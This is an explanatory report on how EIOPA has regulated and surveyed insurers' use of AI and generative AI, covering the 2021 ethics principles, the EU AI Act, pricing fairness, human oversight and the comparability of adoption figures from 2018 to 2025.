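Some members doubted that ethical commitments by firms could solve problems of market structure and competition. Their doubts were reasonable, because competition pushes insurers to use revealing data. The group accepted that voluntary restraint had limits. It pointed to public measures such as Flood Re, a UK scheme that makes home insurance affordable in flood-prone areas, and suggested that governments could subsidise essential cover or guarantee a basic policy. EIOPA has no power to introduce such schemes.

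### From principles to supervision and law

EIOPA said in 2021 that it would use the group's findings to identify possible supervisory initiatives. In its March 2023 statement on differential pricing, it concluded that the repeated price increases at renewal that the group had advised against already breached EU law. The statement also went further than the group's compromise on essential insurance. It covers all non-life insurance, as Arthur Cox pointed out, whereas Ireland's 2022 rules mainly covered price walking in home and motor insurance.

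The EU's AI Act has made some of the principles law. When the group published its report, the Commission's proposal did not list any insurance activity as high-risk. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 lists AI that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Its requirements for high-risk systems mostly address the same topics as the principles, including risk management, data quality, records, human oversight and accuracy. They apply to a life or health insurer's pricing model whatever grade the insurer gives it.

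These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Motor and home insurance pricing, which the group also considered essential, remains outside the high-risk class.

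EIOPA's Opinion of August 2025 covers AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, including those used for motor and home pricing. It kept the expert group's basic method, in which an insurer assesses each system's impact and then chooses a proportionate combination of safeguards. It also kept the main subjects, such as fairness and robustness, though it treated record keeping separately from data governance and gave more prominence to cybersecurity. The larger change was that the Opinion was EIOPA's own guidance for national supervisors, whereas the 2021 principles were outside experts' advice to firms.

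## The surveys of AI and generative AI use

When the expert group was writing its principles, EIOPA's own count of how many insurers used AI was from 2018. EIOPA surveyed insurers about digitalisation in general in 2023 and about generative AI in 2025. Generative AI produces text, images or code and usually runs on a large pre-trained model.

### How EIOPA ran the 2023 survey

EIOPA distributed the questionnaire through national supervisors in the second quarter of 2023 and posted it on its website. EIOPA aimed to cover at least 60% of gross written premiums in each country. The 209 companies that answered together sold life and non-life cover to individuals and businesses, and they included reinsurers, which insure other insurers. EIOPA left out intermediaries, which had taken part in the 2019 review.

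EIOPA says the respondents came from 22 EU member states, but its chart of them includes Iceland and Liechtenstein, which are outside the EU. The chart does not include France, one of the EU's largest insurance markets, or Ireland, whose central bank had recently run a similar survey.

Insurers described their position in 2022 and, for some questions, what they expected over the next three years. EIOPA therefore warned that the answers might not fully reflect generative AI. It also excluded blank answers from most of its results, so the percentages are based on different numbers of insurers.

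### How customers buy insurance

EIOPA published the results in April 2024 together with those of a poll from Eurobarometer, the EU's series of public opinion surveys. In July 2023 the pollsters questioned 26,168 adults across the 27 member states, about 1,000 in most countries. They asked how people had bought insurance in the past two years, and respondents could give more than one answer.

People most often bought insurance in person or by phone from an insurer (34%), followed by an insurer's website (25%). Another 15% had bought through an intermediary other than a bank, 11% through a bank and 11% through a comparison website. Use of insurers' websites differed widely by country, at 55% of people in Ireland and 9% in Luxembourg.

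Younger people, men and those with more education or higher incomes were more likely to buy online. EIOPA noted that digitalisation could affect older people more. The poll probably understates this problem, because the pollsters interviewed people only online and so could not reach those who do not use the internet.

Respondents also reported seeing "dark patterns" more often online than in person. These are sales designs that mislead or rush customers, such as a time limit on a discount.

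Insurers reported that online sales made up 19% of premiums in non-life insurance and 9% in life insurance. They expected both shares to grow, but online sales were still below 10% of total premiums in most markets when EIOPA revisited the subject in March 2026, according to the news outlet Paperjam.

### What insurers used AI for

In non-life insurance, 50% of insurers used AI and a further 30% expected to start within three years. In life insurance, 24% used it and a further 39% expected to start within the same period. Insurers most commonly used AI in customer service.

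| Area of the business | Insurers using AI | Share of the 209 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 85 | 41% |
| Fraud detection | 82 | 39% |
| Claims management | 78 | 37% |
| Sales and distribution | 73 | 35% |
| Pricing | 71 | 34% |
| Underwriting | 62 | 30% |
| Loss prevention | 46 | 22% |

These counts may be too high, because EIOPA suspected that some insurers had included uses they were still planning. Only 27 insurers reported using AI in every area.

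Chatbots were the most common application, used by 64 insurers. AI was used by 51 insurers to predict which customers were likely to leave, as the insurer in the earlier example did with Anna and Ben. In the 2019 review, only six firms had reported price optimisation at renewal. The 51 insurers had the tool they needed to raise prices based on these predictions, but the figure does not show how many did so.

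More recently, the Dutch financial markets authority found that almost half of non-life insurers made higher profit margins on loyal customers than on newer ones (Lehtmets, 2026, *EIOPA's Third IDD Report*). The finding does not depend on whether the insurers used AI.

Insurers had built 66% of their AI applications themselves and bought the other 34%. They were most likely to build their own for pricing and underwriting, and usually bought chatbots and marketing tools.

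The insurers also preferred simpler, explainable models, such as advanced regressions and decision-tree models, although they expected to move gradually towards neural networks. Several used AI in pricing and underwriting only as a "challenger", run alongside the existing model for comparison. Some of the 71 insurers that reported using AI in pricing may therefore not have used it to set any prices.

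In most applications, AI made a suggestion and a person made the final decision. Chatbots, online advertising and decisions to approve or deny claims were more automated. A mistake in a claims decision can harm a customer far more than a poor answer from a chatbot.

Products linked to connected devices were still uncommon. EIOPA found that 17% of the insurers offered one in motor insurance, 10% in household insurance and 7% in health insurance. Using a device usually changed the price of otherwise identical cover by 1% to 10%, and some insurers did not use the device data for pricing.

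### What counted as AI

EIOPA's definition covered systems that operate with some autonomy and use machine learning or "logic- and knowledge based approaches" to work out how to meet an objective. It did not make clear whether this included ordinary pricing models such as generalised linear models, a standard form of regression that insurers have used for decades. Insurers using the same model could therefore have differed on whether to report it as AI.

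In April 2026 EIOPA's chair, Petra Hielkema, asked the EU institutions to exclude generalised linear models and the more flexible generalised additive models from the AI Act's high-risk class when people supervise them. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *The AAE supports EIOPA’s call to clarify the application* (2026) backs the request, arguing that these models are transparent and cannot change without human intervention. It adds that, in its view, they fall outside the Commission's definition of AI.

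In July, EIOPA sent the Commission further arguments in its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). The expert group's broad 2021 definition had taken the opposite approach. There are good reasons for a narrower legal category, but a simple model can still use an unfair rating factor, such as a driver's birthplace.

### How insurers governed AI in 2022

Only 16% of insurers had a dedicated AI strategy, although another 56% expected to develop one within three years. Most relied on their existing data and IT strategies. Most also had no separate section on AI in the risk and solvency assessment that Solvency II requires.

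EIOPA also asked whether insurers had adopted principles similar to those its expert group published in 2021. Several had, but most had not. Some of the latter said they did not use AI yet, and others were preparing their policies for the AI Act. The result suggests that the group's voluntary guidance had not become standard practice about 18 months after publication. Since the insurers' explanations are reasonable, it does not mean that most were using AI without controls.

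Most insurers said that senior management and the board were heavily involved in approving high-impact uses, which was closer to what the group had recommended.

Insurers ranked cyber risk first among the dangers of digitalisation, along with a lack of skills, data privacy and IT resilience. They gave less weight to financial exclusion, unfair treatment and bias. EIOPA suggested that "data privacy issues" might partly cover these concerns, but this is not very convincing, because an insurer can handle data lawfully and securely and still charge one group too much.

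The insurers' forecasts give more reason for concern than their ranking. They expected digitalisation to moderately increase unlawful discrimination or unfair treatment over the next three years. Greater financial inclusion was the only benefit on EIOPA's list that most of them expected to shrink. Insurers may have ranked exclusion below cyberattacks because a cyberattack threatens the insurer itself, whereas exclusion mainly harms customers.

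Some insurers also wanted more data, including access to public health databases and life expectancy by postcode, which again raises the problem of proxies.

Some insurers feared that the AI Act would slow their use of AI, while others found existing governance rules too general and asked supervisors to explain what they expected. EIOPA promised to clarify its expectations and did so in its 2025 Opinion.

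### The generative AI survey

EIOPA launched its second survey in May 2025 and limited it to generative AI, partly to keep the exercise simple and partly because of the technology's "unique characteristics" (EIOPA, 2025). It published the results on 2 February 2026 in its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026).

The sample was larger than in 2023, with 347 insurers from 25 countries. They accounted for an estimated 80% of EU gross written premiums, according to *EIOPA Survey on Generative AI Shows Swift But Cautious Adoption* (2026), a summary by the consultancy iason. Coverage that high would be hard to reach without French insurers.

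Sixty-five per cent of insurers reported using generative AI, and another 23 per cent planned to start within three years. Their main aim was to work more efficiently and cut costs. More than half also wanted to improve customers' experience and their own decision-making.

EIOPA (2026) stated that most insurers were still at the proof-of-concept stage with generative AI, testing whether an application works before putting it into regular use. Taken literally, this means that fewer than a third of the insurers surveyed had generative AI in regular use, since more than half of the 65% using it were still testing it. However, iason describes most *applications*, not most insurers, as being at this stage. On that reading, the share could be higher, because an insurer with one finished tool and four trials would count as a regular user.

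According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), the insurers described 957 use cases. Of these, 64% were internal, such as tools that extract data from invoices, draft emails or help programmers. The other 36%, about 345, were customer-facing and included chatbots and voicebots. Lehtmets reports that 75% of the customer-facing applications were at the proof-of-concept stage, so fewer than 90 had progressed further.

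The 64% and 36% are shares of use cases, not of insurers or customers. A single chatbot may deal with all of an insurer's customers, while ten internal tools may each help one small team. EIOPA counted underwriting assistants and the extraction of data from medical reports as internal uses, but an error in either could affect a customer's cover or claim.

### Human oversight and AI agents

Most of the systems helped people make decisions. Only 84 of the 957 use cases, or 9%, involved AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Of these 84, 49 were customer-facing and 35 were internal.

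Most of the agents were at an early stage, but a few were in regular use, including chatbots that inform customers about their claims and systems that summarise calls. DLA Piper reports that insurers expected agents to spread within three to five years, especially in claims, underwriting and fraud detection. The 2021 expert group wanted the strongest safeguards in these areas.

Keeping a person in charge works better for some generative tools than for others. A claims handler who receives a one-page summary of a 40-page medical file can catch an invented operation by looking for it in the file. But the handler will notice that the summary omits an operation only by reading all 40 pages, which the tool was supposed to make unnecessary.

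Oversight of chatbots also raises a legal problem. EIOPA's *Third IDD application report* (2026), on the Insurance Distribution Directive, draws on two surveys of national supervisors. When EIOPA presented the report in March 2026, it noted that the directive gives no detailed guidance on advice from AI and that there was scope to clarify the rules (EIOPA, 2026). The directive requires people who sell insurance to have adequate knowledge and a good reputation. As Lehtmets points out, software cannot meet this requirement, so it is unclear who answers for its advice.

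Supervisors also find such advice hard to investigate, because a chatbot's answers vary between models and over time. Sometimes a screenshot is the only evidence. Insurers can help by recording what customers ask and how the system replies, as *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) recommends. But those records would not cover general-purpose tools run by companies outside the EU, which can advise European customers without a licence.

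### Reliance on outside models

Insurers tended to buy finished products for general tasks such as office work. For their core business they often preferred to build their own applications on top of models from technology companies or open-source models. "In-house" therefore means something different from what it usually meant in 2023. An insurer can inspect the training data of a pricing model it fits itself, but it usually cannot do so when it builds a claims assistant on an outside company's model.

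Insurers adapted these models in two main ways:

- **Retrieval.** Before the model answers, the system searches the insurer's own documents and gives the model the relevant passages. A question about a burst pipe, for example, would bring up the policy's clause on water damage. This reduces the risk of invented answers and leaves the model unchanged. The survey found that 38% of respondents used it.
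- **Fine-tuning.** The insurer trains the model further on its own data, which changes the model itself. This costs more, and 21% used it.

Another 27% used neither method and took the models as they were.

Insurers' most common concern was hallucination, in which a model produces a plausible but false statement. Cybersecurity and data protection came next. The main obstacles to adoption were privacy and security, compliance with regulation, and a shortage of skilled staff.

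Insurers already depended on a few large technology companies in 2023, when almost 80% used them for cloud storage. Insurers cited the AI Act and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's rules on IT risk in financial firms, as ways to manage the risk from suppliers. These rules can improve an insurer's contracts and backup plans, but they cannot prevent many insurers that use the same model from having the same problem at once.

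EIOPA and the two other European Supervisory Authorities raised a similar concern about cyberattacks in July 2026. Their *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (2026) warned that AI tools could quickly find weaknesses in infrastructure that many firms share.

### How many insurers have AI policies

In the 2025 survey, 49% of insurers had a dedicated AI policy. Among those using generative AI, the share was almost 70%, according to Mitton and Smith. The remaining users, about 70 insurers, had no such policy, although many may only have been running trials.

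EIOPA compared the 49% with "only a quarter in 2023", but the text of its report on the 2023 survey does not give the 2023 figure. The closest result is the 16% of insurers with a dedicated AI strategy. However, a strategy sets out what a firm wants to do with AI, while a policy usually sets rules for using it, and a firm can have one without the other.

EIOPA may have arrived at the quarter by counting only insurers that used AI. If all the insurers with a strategy were among the 61% that reported using AI in one part of the survey, they made up about 26% of those users (16 ÷ 61). Comparing that share with the 49% would be unfair, because the 49% includes insurers that do not use generative AI. The quarter could equally come from a separate question about policies.

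Written rules have probably become more common, since 49% is well above both earlier figures and a change in the sample is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But it is unclear whether the share doubled. Having a policy is also weak evidence of what an insurer does in practice, and DLA Piper notes that far fewer companies had adopted comprehensive AI governance.

### Why the adoption figures do not form a trend

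EIOPA's three headline figures for AI use, 31%, 50% and 65%, look like a steady rise, but they measure different things.

| | 2018 questionnaire | 2023 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 31% | 50% | 65% |
| Respondents | 222 insurers and intermediaries | 209 insurers | 347 insurers |
| Business covered | Motor and health | Non-life (24% in life) | Life and non-life |
| Technology | AI or machine learning | AI, broadly defined | Generative AI only |
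| Trials | Separate, at 24% | Not separated in the headline figure | Included |

The most important change between the surveys is the technology they cover. An insurer that has priced motor policies with machine learning since 2017 but does not use generative AI would count as a user in the first two columns but not in the third. An insurer that first used AI in 2025, when it began testing a writing assistant, would count only in the third.

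The treatment of trials also makes the rise look steeper. Adding the 24% of firms that were testing AI in 2018 to the 31% that actively used it gives 55%, which is much closer to 65%. Blank answers have a similar effect, because EIOPA included them when it calculated the 31% but generally excluded them in 2023. Without them, the 2018 figure would be 37%.

The wording of a question can change the result, even within one survey. The 50% comes from a 2023 question about the use of AI in different lines of business. The share of insurers using AI was 61% based on answers to the next question, which EIOPA used for its figures on areas such as claims and pricing. An insurer that used AI only in life insurance, or only in a company-wide chatbot, could be counted in the 61% but not the 50%. Some insurers may also have included planned uses. EIOPA preferred the 50% because it considered those answers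 more complete.

This gap of 11 percentage points, among the same insurers in the same year, is more than half the apparent 19-point increase between the first two headline figures. EIOPA was cautious about that increase and called the 2023 results "somewhat in line" with those of 2019.

Insurers' use of AI very probably grew between 2018 and 2025, but these figures cannot show how quickly. In 2023, insurers' plans implied that 80% would be using AI in non-life insurance within three years. The 2025 survey cannot test that forecast because it covered only generative AI. At least 65% of the insurers sampled in 2025 used AI of some kind, and the share was probably higher because some insurers use only conventional models.
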